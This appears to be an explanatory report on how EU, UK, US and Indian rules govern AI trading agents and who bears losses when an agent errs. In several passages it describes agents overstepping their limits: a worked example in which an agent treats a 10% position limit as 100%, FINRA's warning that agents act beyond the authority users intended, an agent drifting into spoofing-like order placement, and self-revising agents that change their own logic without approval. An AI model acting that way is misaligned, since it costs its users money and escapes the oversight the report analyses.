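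Some firms use AI to generate trading signals, which conventional algorithms then act on, often without human intervention. ESMA lists reinforcement learning, deep learning and generative AI among the methods used. It expects firms to consider the full range of signals a model could produce when they set pre-trade controls. For example, if a model's signals normally call for positions between 0% and 4% of an account but could call for 400%, the firm has to set controls that can handle a 400% signal.

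If code turns a language model's choices into orders and sends them, the firm has to test the model as part of the system, even if it calls the model a source of signals. RTS 6 exempts an algorithm from this testing only if it makes investment decisions and leaves the execution to people using non-automated means.

A firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules, even if the supplier is outside the EU and isn't authorized as an investment firm there. The same would apply to a language model rented from a US company. The firm needs to adequately understand and control the algorithm's design, testing and operation, and it needs a contract that gives it enough information to prove compliance. If a firm can't meet technical requirements alone, ESMA lets it meet them through commitments from the supplier. A small firm using a general-purpose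 model on standard terms will probably struggle to get those commitments.

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and, short of a ban, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk uses. These include designing systems so that people can oversee them. ESMA says AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently in the high-risk category, although the EU reviews the list every year. A trading firm's duty to supervise its system therefore comes from financial law for now. Under the AI Act, a system that interacts directly with people may still have to tell them that it is AI.

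Supervisors are likely to ask more about AI from 2027. Cyprus Mail's *EU financial regulator targets AI and tokenisation in new supervision drive* (2026) reports that, as part of a new joint priority, ESMA and national regulators will examine how financial firms use AI. According to Legal 500's *ESMA Sets Its 2027 Supervisory Agenda* (2026), they will start with technology in core activities that affect clients. Brokers that offer trading agents may therefore attract attention before firms that trade only their own money. The priority does not add any rules.

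A separate legislative proposal would move key rules for trading venues from MiFID II into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, according to Arendt's summary, *MIP EU Commission proposes radical overhaul of trading and post trading infrastructures*.

### The UK version

The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, and its version of Article 16 also requires monitoring by the trader and an independent function. The UK's answer on supervision by exception is therefore the same as the EU's, although ESMA's briefing has no formal role in the UK. Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm, describes the UK regime as RTS 6 plus related rules in the FCA's Handbook, mainly in chapter MAR 7A. Banks must also follow the PRA Rulebook's *Algorithmic Trading*, which covers information about trading limits, the results of each system test and any action the firm took afterward.

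UK regulators are moving several inherited EU rules into their own rulebooks, but RTS 6 was still in force in autumn 2026. National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions* describes a minor proposed change, open for comments until 6 November, that would remove short-selling labels from RTS 6's record-keeping requirements. The FCA evidently still expects firms to use the regulation. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* describes a larger reform that would move RTS 7, the technical standards for trading venues' systems, into the FCA's Handbook and abolish RTS 8, on market making. The FCA expects to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027.

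The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) provides the best recent evidence on compliance. The FCA read the latest self-assessments and validation reports from ten principal trading firms of different sizes, then questioned the firms about particular areas. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran these on an internal server to stop orders that broke a limit from leaving the firm. Self-assessments had improved since the previous review in 2018.

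Governance and testing were weaker at some firms. Some self-assessments left out whole parts of RTS 6, such as outsourcing and compliance training. At some firms, compliance staff didn't know enough about the algorithms to challenge the traders, and nobody had documented who was responsible for certain controls. Firms that used outside algorithms relied on the supplier's simulation tests, and some didn't understand well how the supplier had developed them. This is worrying even with conventional algorithms, and general-purpose language models are much harder to understand.

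Some of the good practices would suit an autonomous portfolio system. Firms sent small pilot trades before full deployment and quickly added new periods of market stress to their test data. Some also checked whether staff had misclassified a material change as minor. Some firms reviewed a random sample of closed market abuse alerts, which can reveal whether staff are dismissing real problems.

The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to an information request, disclosed that the regulator had used attestations to require two firms to formally confirm their progress. The review is of limited help to an owner who wants to rely on alerts, because it covered only firms that trade their own money and its published findings contain almost nothing about real-time monitoring. It did find that at some firms a few people handled a large volume of market abuse alerts,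 a staffing problem that supervision by exception can also create.

### The US

The US has no close equivalent of Article 16 for stock trading. The SEC's 2010 market access rule instead requires automatic controls at any broker that has access to an exchange or gives its customers access. The broker must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that fall outside appropriate price or size limits, or that appear to be duplicates. Its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

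These controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for certain checks that another broker can perform. A customer's instruction that an LLM agent never spend more than $5,000 therefore doesn't count as one of these controls. The broker needs a limit in its own systems that neither the customer nor the agent can change.

A US broker can thus let a system trade while people wait for alerts, provided its controls and supervision are reasonably designed for the risk. This standard is flexible, but the SEC can penalize firms that fail to meet it, as it did Knight Capital.

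FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, adds a general duty to supervise. Its 2015 guidance on algorithmic trading recommends practices for assessing risk, developing and testing software, and monitoring live systems. Since 2017, anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for stocks has also had to register with FINRA as a securities trader and pass an exam. The same requirement applies to anyone who supervises or directs that work day to day.

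This registration rule assumes that a person designs the strategy. If a language model writes most of it, a firm may find it hard to say who was primarily responsible for the design. The strategy's supervisor must still register, so someone at the firm remains accountable for it. The rule doesn't apply to retail customers who write their own agents.

FINRA treats its rules as technology-neutral, so they already apply to firms that use generative AI. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, lists AI agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk. The report suggests that firms consider where they need a "human in the loop", but it creates no new duty for humans to approve or watch each trade.

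Futures come under the CFTC, which tried and abandoned a more detailed approach. Its proposed Regulation AT, published in 2015, would have required some trading firms to register and would have set standards for controls and testing. It would also have given the agency access to firms' source code, which many in the industry strongly opposed. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and later that year adopted three principles for futures exchanges:

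- An exchange must have rules for traders that prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading.
- It must put all electronic orders through its own pre-trade risk controls.
- It must promptly notify the CFTC of significant disruptions.

Under these principles, much of what a futures trader must do depends on the exchange. This lets exchanges update their controls quickly, and the five-second pause of May 2010 shows how useful an exchange's own control can be. But an exchange sees only the orders it receives, so it can't tell whether a trader's portfolio model has processed the news incorrectly or whether anyone is available to answer an alert.

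### India's framework for retail algorithms

India has rules that address brokers' customers directly, whereas most EU and US rules reach them only through their brokers. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, issued a framework for retail investors who trade by algorithm. After two delays, SEBI decided that the framework would apply to all brokers from 1 April 2026.

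Every algorithmic order must carry an identifier from the exchange. Companies that supply algorithms must get the exchange's approval and act as the broker's agents, so the broker can't blame a supplier when a customer complains. Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them, through their broker, only if the algorithms exceed the exchanges' threshold of ten orders a second.

SEBI also classifies algorithms as "white box" if users can see and reproduce their logic, and "black box" if they can't. The supplier of a black box algorithm has to register as a research analyst, keep a research report on each algorithm, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes.

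An LLM agent sold to retail customers would almost certainly be a black box. A supplier that changed the agent's logic every night could have to register it again every day, so the framework strongly favors stable products. A customer who builds an agent at home and sends 500 orders a day will normally stay far below the threshold of ten orders a second. The threshold catches fast systems, but many of the failures described earlier came from slow agents making poor decisions.

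India's rules therefore allow supervision by exception but are strict about traceability. The customer doesn't have to watch the system, but the broker must monitor the orders it receives, and the exchange can use a kill switch to stop orders from a particular algorithm. These controls work even if the customer is asleep, though the exchange will probably notice only trading that looks abnormal from outside.

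### The rules side by side

| | EU and UK | US stocks | US futures | India, retail algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must monitor | The trader in charge, plus risk management or an independent risk function | The broker's supervisory and surveillance staff | The exchange, with further duties under its rules | The broker and the exchange |
| How fast | Alerts within five seconds; action as soon as possible | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff; no set response time | No set response time | No set response time |
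| Who can stop trading | The firm, through its kill function | The broker | The exchange | The exchange, for one algorithm at a time |
| What must be tested | Algorithms before launch and after material changes; systems under stress every year | The broker's controls, through a review at least once a year | Depends largely on the exchange's rules | Algorithms that need registration, under exchange procedures |
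| Who is liable to the regulator | The investment firm, even for bought-in algorithms | The broker with market access | The exchange for its controls; traders for breaking its rules | The broker, including for suppliers acting as its agents |

A firm that operates in several of these markets could use the EU standard for monitoring and add the US requirement that the broker alone controls its limits. It would still have to meet local registration and reporting rules.

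### Whether the rules fit systems that change

The case for keeping the existing rules is that they regulate orders and responsibility, whatever technology produced the order. A $20,000 limit blocks a $50,000 order whether it comes from a person, a formula or a language model. A firm that outsources its model keeps the legal duty. In the worst failures described earlier, firms also broke existing rules, so better compliance might have prevented those failures without a new law. Old code, missing limits and unread alerts caused the damage at Knight and Citigroup, where no AI was involved.

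Rules written for a particular type of model could also become outdated quickly. Regulators would have to decide whether a system was "AI" before applying them, and firms would have a reason to argue that theirs wasn't. A general duty to test and control every trading system avoids that dispute.

The opposing argument is that the rules depend on algorithms being stable enough to test. ESMA says algorithms must be "testable and controllable", and that each strategy must be distinguishable and produce observable behavior. Conventional code usually gives the same order for the same inputs, but Barton and colleagues found that LLM agents often don't when rerun. An agent that passes a test once may therefore still behave incorrectly when given the same inputs again.

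Suppose an agent misreads its mandate in one decision out of 200. A test of 100 decisions has a 61% chance of missing the fault. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 independent decisions without an error. An agent with an error rate of one in 1,000 that decides every five minutes during the US trading day would still make a mistake about every 13 trading days.

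The tester can run 3,000 simulated decisions cheaply, but the result applies only to the version of the model tested. If the supplier updates the model, the firm has to test it again, but it may not know about the update. The simulated situations also have to resemble those the agent will face, which is hard to ensure when the agent reads any news story.

Self-revising agents conflict with the rules more directly. Article 11 of RTS 6 requires a person designated by senior management to review each proposed material change before it reaches live trading. AllPath could apply its nightly revisions without prior approval because it was a personal project with no real money at stake. An EU investment firm couldn't let a live system make material changes this way, even with excellent alarms and a tested kill function.

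Existing rules seem adequate for stopping oversized, duplicate or badly priced orders. They seem less adequate for an agent that makes poor choices while staying within every limit, because no pre-trade control can detect that it is buying the wrong company's shares. Regulators could specify how many times firms should repeat tests on a system whose answers vary, and whether a supplier's model update always counts as a material change. ESMA's list of changes that may need new tests leaves firms some room to decide that an update is not material.

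Until regulators answer those questions, a firm can fix the model version where its supplier allows that, and treat every new version as a material change. It can also base the launch limits in Article 8 on how much its tests have established. An agent that has completed only 300 test decisions without an error could still make one mistake in every 100, or almost one per trading day if it makes a decision every five minutes. Its initial limits should be low enough for the account to survive mistakes at that rate.

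## Who is responsible for a delegated investment decision

Software can't owe anyone a duty or pay compensation, so when an autonomous system loses money through a mistake, a person or company must bear the loss. Regulators can fine a firm that breaks the rules described above, but a fine doesn't by itself repay the customer. What the customer can recover depends mostly on who supplied the system and whether the law treats the system's output as that supplier's advice.

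### One loss under three arrangements

Suppose a customer has $100,000 in an account and limits any one stock to 10% of it. The system misreads the limit as 100% and puts $60,000 into one company. The stock falls 10% in overnight trading, and the monitor sends an alert, but the customer is asleep. By morning the stock is down 30%, and the customer sells.

The position loses $18,000. A permitted position of $10,000 would have lost $3,000, so the mistake cost the customer $15,000, assuming their other investments didn't change in value. The customer lost $5,000 of that before the alert and $10,000 after it. If the system had obeyed the limit but picked a bad stock, the customer would normally have no claim against anyone.

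| Arrangement | What the customer is owed | Best claim for the $15,000 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed manager uses the system | Care, loyalty and suitable investments | The manager broke the agreed limit | Proving how much the mistake cost |
| A broker offers its own agent | Proper handling of instructions, and more if the agent's choices count as recommendations | The agent didn't follow the instructions | Terms that leave losses with the customer |
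| The customer connects an outside agent | Proper handling of orders by the broker; whatever the developer's contract promises | The developer's agent misread the limit | The broker did what the agent told it, and developers are hard to sue for purely financial losses |

### When a licensed manager uses the system

In the US, an investment adviser that manages a client's money has a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty in the client's interest. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation of the Investment Advisers Act, care includes giving advice that suits the client's objectives and monitoring the account throughout the relationship. Loyalty means the adviser can't put its own interests ahead of the client's and must disclose conflicts of interest. The adviser and client can agree on a narrow service, but the Act voids any term in which the client waives the Act's protection.

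In February 2017, SEC staff issued nonbinding guidance on robo-advisers, which are legally bound by the same fiduciary duty as human advisers. The guidance suggested that firms tell clients how much people are involved in managing the account and when the firm might override the algorithm, for example by halting trading in a stressed market. A manager who is alerted only to anomalies should therefore explain that a person may look at an account only after an alarm. SEC staff also wanted firms to test their code, monitor it after launch, and design questionnaires that catch contradictory answers, such as those of a client who can't afford losses but picks an aggressive portfolio.

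In the example, the manager promised a 10% limit and broke it. It hardly matters that the client was asleep when the alert came, because the client was paying the manager to watch the account. In 1979 the US Supreme Court decided that the Advisers Act lets clients sue to cancel the contract and get back what they paid the adviser, but not for damages. To recover the $15,000, the client would rely on the contract or on state law, often in arbitration.

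The EU rule is more explicit about automation. Before a firm recommends an investment or trades for a client, it has to check that the decision suits the client's objectives, tolerance for risk, ability to bear losses, and knowledge. Under Article 54 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565, a firm that uses an automated system has the same responsibility for this assessment as one that doesn't. Similarly, RTS 6 leaves a firm responsible for algorithms it has bought. But Article 54 doesn't set compensation, which EU law leaves largely to national courts, so the same client could find a claim easier to prove in one country than in another.

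### AXA Rosenberg's hidden error

The SEC's 2011 case against AXA Rosenberg shows that a manager can be liable for a model error, and that hiding the error makes the liability worse. In 2007 a programmer's mistake disabled one of the main risk controls in the quantitative model the firm used to manage portfolios. An employee found the error in June 2009, and senior managers learned of it that month.

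According to the SEC's order, a senior official told the others to keep quiet and declined to fix the error right away. The firm corrected the code that autumn but didn't tell clients until April 2010, after learning that SEC examiners were coming. In the meantime, it blamed its poor results on market volatility and other causes.

The error affected more than 600 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. In February 2011, three AXA Rosenberg companies agreed to repay that amount and pay a $25 million penalty. Barr Rosenberg, who had helped found the business and develop the model, later paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. None of them admitted or denied the findings.

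The SEC charged the companies with misleading clients about the error and with failing to have procedures to make sure the model worked as intended. It didn't treat the bug itself as fraud. The second charge would apply even to a manager who had hidden nothing. The first matters for anyone who answers alerts, because market volatility is a convenient explanation for a loss and a client can't check it. Once staff know that a fault caused part of the loss, they can't keep giving clients that explanation.

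AXA Rosenberg's clients got their money back because a regulator found the problem and the firm could afford to pay them $217 million. Two Sigma's clients were in a similar position. A retail customer whose agent runs on a laptop has no examiner checking the code and no manager with the money to cover the losses.

### When a broker offers its own agent

A US broker has fewer duties than an adviser. Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker that recommends a trade or strategy to a retail customer has to act in the customer's best interest when making the recommendation. If the customer chooses the trade without a recommendation, the regulation doesn't apply. Brokers that offer trading agents therefore have a strong reason to describe every trade as the customer's own.

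Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement* makes the customer solely responsible for deciding whether a strategy is suitable. The customer types instructions, the software turns them into confirmation screens, and the customer checks and accepts them. The agent then trades without warning until someone stops it. Public describes the trades as "self-directed" and says that it gives no advice.

In the example, responsibility depends largely on where the 10% became 100%. If the confirmation screen showed 100% and the customer accepted it, Public can argue that the customer had a duty to check it. If the screen showed 10% and the agent bought $60,000 of stock anyway, the trade violated the customer's instructions, and the customer has a much stronger claim.

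Even then, the customer could recover little under the contract. Public excludes all damages related to "Content", which includes the software's interpretations and confirmations. It caps most other liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months, so a customer who paid $10 a month could get at most $120 of the $15,000. Customers also agree to cover Public's losses and legal costs from claims arising from their use of the service.

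These limits apply only as far as the law allows. New York law governs the agreement, and New York courts generally don't enforce such limits when a firm was grossly negligent. Federal securities law also voids terms that waive a broker's duties under that law. If the agent's choices counted as recommendations, Public couldn't use its contract to avoid its duties under Regulation Best Interest.

The central dispute is whether an agent's suggestions and actions are recommendations. Roberts reports that Robinhood doesn't consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it likens their suggestions and actions to something a customer hears from the internet or a friend. That seems right when the customer tells an agent to buy $200 of Ford stock. It seems much less convincing when the customer tells it to look for opportunities overnight, because the agent then chooses the stock, the amount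 and the time, and has access to the account, which a friend usually doesn't.

A broker that offers customers an agentic tool could also become an investment adviser. According to Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), the legal test is whether a firm is in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. The law firm thinks a tool that generates advice could meet that test. Brokers have an exception for advice that is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and earns them no special compensation, but in 2019 the SEC took the view that a broker with unlimited discretion over an account does not qualify. Brokers can argue that the discretion belongs to the customer's own agent, though this is harder to argue when the broker built the agent.

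Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* shows how a broker might try to make users responsible for an agent's trades. The agreement covers employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, so customers' terms may differ. Robinhood says it operates the tools, the interface and the connection to the account, and calls the agent a "first-party experience". But it attributes the agent's output to an outside company's language model and makes the tester responsible for the strategy and the trades.

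Some of the testing terms matter a great deal for supervision by exception:

- With approvals switched off, scheduled tasks can run as often as every minute and keep trading until the tester pauses or deletes them.
- Pausing the agent stops new instructions but doesn't cancel orders that Robinhood has already received.
- A notice counts as received when Robinhood sends it, whether or not the tester sees it.
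- The agent doesn't pass on complaints that testers make in the chat.

Under a term like the third, the sleeping customer would legally have received the alert. A broker could then argue that the customer should have prevented the $10,000 loss that followed. Public requires customers to take "immediate action" to limit losses, and courts often refuse compensation for losses that a claimant could reasonably have avoided. It is less clear that a customer can reasonably be expected to wake up, particularly if the broker sold the product as one that works overnight.

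### When the customer connects an outside agent

A broker has a much better argument that an investment decision wasn't its own when the customer uses an outside agent. Robinhood treats the account as self-directed and tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours" when an agent places the orders. It also says it doesn't control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit these agents.

| | Robinhood, outside agent | Public, its own agent |
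|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the agent | A company the customer chooses, or the customer | Public |
| Approval before each trade | The customer can tell the agent not to ask | None once the agent is active |
| Who has to monitor it | The customer | The customer |
| Who bears the losses, under the terms | The customer | The customer |
| What the broker accepts | No responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions | At most a year's fees, with wide exclusions |

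The contracts lead to almost the same result, even though Public built its agent and Robinhood didn't build the outside ones. The contract doesn't give customers more protection for using a broker's own agent, so any extra protection would have to come from the law on recommendations and advice.

In the example, Robinhood received a valid order for $60,000 of stock and carried it out. If the customer had given the 10% limit only to the agent, Robinhood couldn't have known about it. The customer could still have a claim if Robinhood itself made a mistake, such as filling one order twice or ignoring a trade limit set in its own app. Customers therefore have a good reason to set limits at the broker as well as in the prompt.

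A customer's claim against the developer starts with the contract between them, which may promise very little. The customer could also claim negligence, but US courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses outside a contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026. It compensates for injury, property damage and lost data, so a trading loss on its own doesn't qualify. If the customer built the agent from a general-purpose model, the only developers may be the customer and the model's provider.

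The evidence is also split up. The broker has the orders, the developer may have the prompts and the model's replies, and the customer may have only a chat window. Someone who trades this way should keep a dated copy of the instructions and every later change, because without one it is hard to prove that the limit was ever 10%.

Agents can also break the law on their owners' behalf. For example, an agent might learn that placing and cancelling large orders moves the price its way. That looks like spoofing, but spoofing requires an intention to cancel, and the owner may not have known what the agent was doing. Hall (2026), in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, notes that securities law often assumes an identifiable human who made a decision and formed an intent. Robinhood makes its testers responsible for manipulative trading by the agent whether or not they intended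 it. A contract can determine who pays whom, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

### What US regulators have said

On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about agents on retail brokerage platforms. They asked thirteen questions and wanted written answers by 31 July. Several go straight to the dispute over responsibility:

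- What obligations and liability do AI developers have when their agents trade for retail investors?
- Does a customer's choice of an outside agent reduce any of the broker's duties?
- When would an agent or its developer have to register as a broker or adviser?
- Must agents, or the people who provide or control them, act in the user's best interest?
- Does the SEC have enough legal power, or does Congress need to act?

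They also asked whether the SEC had approved any of the launches, whether it required safeguards such as position limits and transaction logs, and whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on invented or manipulated information.

The SEC does not appear to have answered the letter publicly by the deadline. elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, found no public response as of 13 August. This is weak evidence, because the source is a personal blog written with help from ChatGPT, and it miscounts the letter's seven signatures as eight. The SEC may have replied privately, as agencies sometimes do. The signatories belong to the minority party and can't force an answer.

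Atkins had already said, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. That covers a licensed manager and probably a broker that offers its own agent. As elmerdata.ai argues, it doesn't cover the letter's main case, in which a customer connects another company's agent to a brokerage account, because it isn't clear who has deployed the agent.

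More guidance doesn't seem close. In October, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026) reported that the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division had told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands". The director thought guidance might come "too limited and too late". This is reasonable advice for advisers, who already know that the fiduciary duty applies, but it is less useful to customers who don't know whether anyone owes them a duty.

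In July 2023 the SEC proposed a more specific rule that would have required brokers and advisers to identify conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they use with investors, and to eliminate or neutralize any that put the firm's interests first. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Foster and Sherman urged the SEC to return to the issues the proposal raised.

That rule would have done little about the $15,000 loss, because misreading a limit isn't a conflict of interest. It was better suited to an agent that trades too often because its broker earns money from each trade. The customer might never notice, since every trade would be within the limits and trigger no alarm. Existing duties to disclose and manage conflicts still apply to advisers, and to brokers when they make recommendations, so the withdrawal matters most for agents whose trades count as self-directed.

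FINRA has described the risks without adding any requirements. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists trade execution agents among six types that brokerage firms are starting to explore. It warns that agents may act beyond the scope and authority the user intended, as happened with the 10% limit, and that their reasoning can be hard to trace afterwards. These observations concern agents that firms use, and they don't settle how far a firm's duties extend to an agent that its customer brings.

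### The Mills Review in the UK

The UK has looked at the issue more broadly. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, expects people to delegate more and more, and describes five roles for the human:

| Role | What the AI does | What the person does |
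|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Does the task |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the person | Plans and acts with the AI |
| Consultant | Compares options and recommends one | Decides |
| Approver | Prepares an action | Authorizes it |
| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | Monitors the outcomes |

Supervision by exception is at the far end of this range, or slightly beyond it, because the person monitors outcomes only when an alert arrives. Mills expects harder questions about consent, accountability and redress to replace questions about accuracy as people move toward that end. Accountability also becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside providers. He doubts that full autonomy would fit the current rules or be acceptable to the British public.

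One in five UK adults is open to AI making decisions for them, according to a survey of more than 5,000 consumers for the review. About 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Claude for financial advice, but few realize that the formal routes to redress won't apply. The first figure probably overstates how many would hand over their savings, because it is much easier to say you are open to it in a survey. The lack of awareness is more worrying, because people usually find out about redress only after they have lost money.

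Mills's first recommendation is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", the boundary between activities that need the FCA's authorization and those that don't. The UK draws this boundary by activity. A general-purpose model can therefore influence someone's investments without clear oversight, even if a firm doing something similar would need a license. In the example, a UK customer could take a complaint about a licensed manager to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, but probably couldn't do so with a complaint about the company behind a general-purpose agent.

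Mills considers the existing framework sound for firms inside the perimeter. The Consumer Duty requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the senior managers regime makes named individuals accountable for parts of a firm. No firm that contributed to the review wanted to change that model, although many were working out how to keep complying with it as they automate. Mills agrees that it still applies but thinks firms and regulators need to settle how it works with more autonomous systems. A senior manager might ask, for instance, whether a tested alarm and a staffed rota are enough to show that they took reasonable care.

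Firms have reasons to prefer rules they already know, so industry support for the current regime isn't strong evidence that it protects customers. The UK approach lets a regulator judge a firm by what happened to its customers, even if no rule mentions agents, but it covers only authorized firms.

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) makes seven recommendations for the board to consider, but doesn't change any rules. Mills wanted the FCA to speed up the groundwork without rushing into writing rules.

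### Customer, broker or developer

The case for holding the customer responsible is that the customer chose the agent, wrote the instructions, decided how much to risk and would have kept any profit. If brokers had to refund losses, customers could take huge gambles, keep the winnings and leave the broker to cover the losses. The customer is also the only one who knows whether they can afford to lose the money.

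But customers control much less than this suggests. They can't inspect the model, and they may not know that an update has changed it. DXRG's researchers found that the platform around an agent shaped its behavior more than most of what users wrote. It is also hard to blame customers for failing to watch a product they bought so that they wouldn't have to watch it.

Brokers are in the best position to stop a bad order. Every order passes through their systems, they hold a license, and they can set limits that neither the agent nor a careless customer can loosen. In the example, a 10% limit at the broker would have prevented the entire $15,000 loss. Brokers also profit when agents bring in more customers and trades, so it seems fair for them to pay for some of the safeguards.

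A broker can't always recognize a bad decision. Putting 60% of an account in one stock is legal, and some people do it on purpose. If brokers had to pay whenever an outside agent chose badly, they would need to judge every trade as an adviser would, or ban outside agents altogether. Some customers would then give an agent their password and let it use the ordinary app, where it would be harder to monitor and wouldn't be limited to a separate account.

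Often only the developer can fix a fault in a trading agent. If one popular agent misread a limit, the error could affect thousands of accounts at once. If it cost 10,000 customers $15,000 each, the total would be $150 million, and no individual customer or broker could have corrected the model. Liability would give the developer a reason to test for such errors before release, and the developer could spread the cost across all its users.

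It would be difficult to prove that the developer was at fault, though. The customer's prompt, a broker's tool or a bad data feed may have contributed, and the agent may not repeat its mistake when someone reruns the case. The company behind a general-purpose model may not know that a customer is trading with it. It makes more sense to hold a developer responsible if it sells an agent specifically for trading, since it chose that use and can test the agent for it.

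It would be fairer to divide losses among the customer, the broker and the agent's supplier than to make one of them bear every loss. Each loss should fall on whoever could most easily have prevented the mistake. If the customer typed 100% instead of 10%, the customer should pay. If the broker offered a 10% limit that didn't work, the broker should pay. If the agent misread a clear instruction, its supplier should pay, and when the supplier is the broker, it is hard to see why the customer should get less protection than a licensed manager's client. Public's terms put nearly all of these losses on the customer.

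This approach works only if someone can establish where the mistake happened. Brokers could help by recording each order, the limits in force and whether a person approved it, and by giving customers a copy. If the broker supplies the agent, it could also record the customer's instructions and how the agent interpreted them; for outside agents, the developer would have to keep that record. Foster and Sherman asked the SEC whether it requires transaction logs and a process for customer disputes. Both requirements would be useful even if the liability question takes years to settle, because a complete record gives a customer a chance of winning under any of the three positions.
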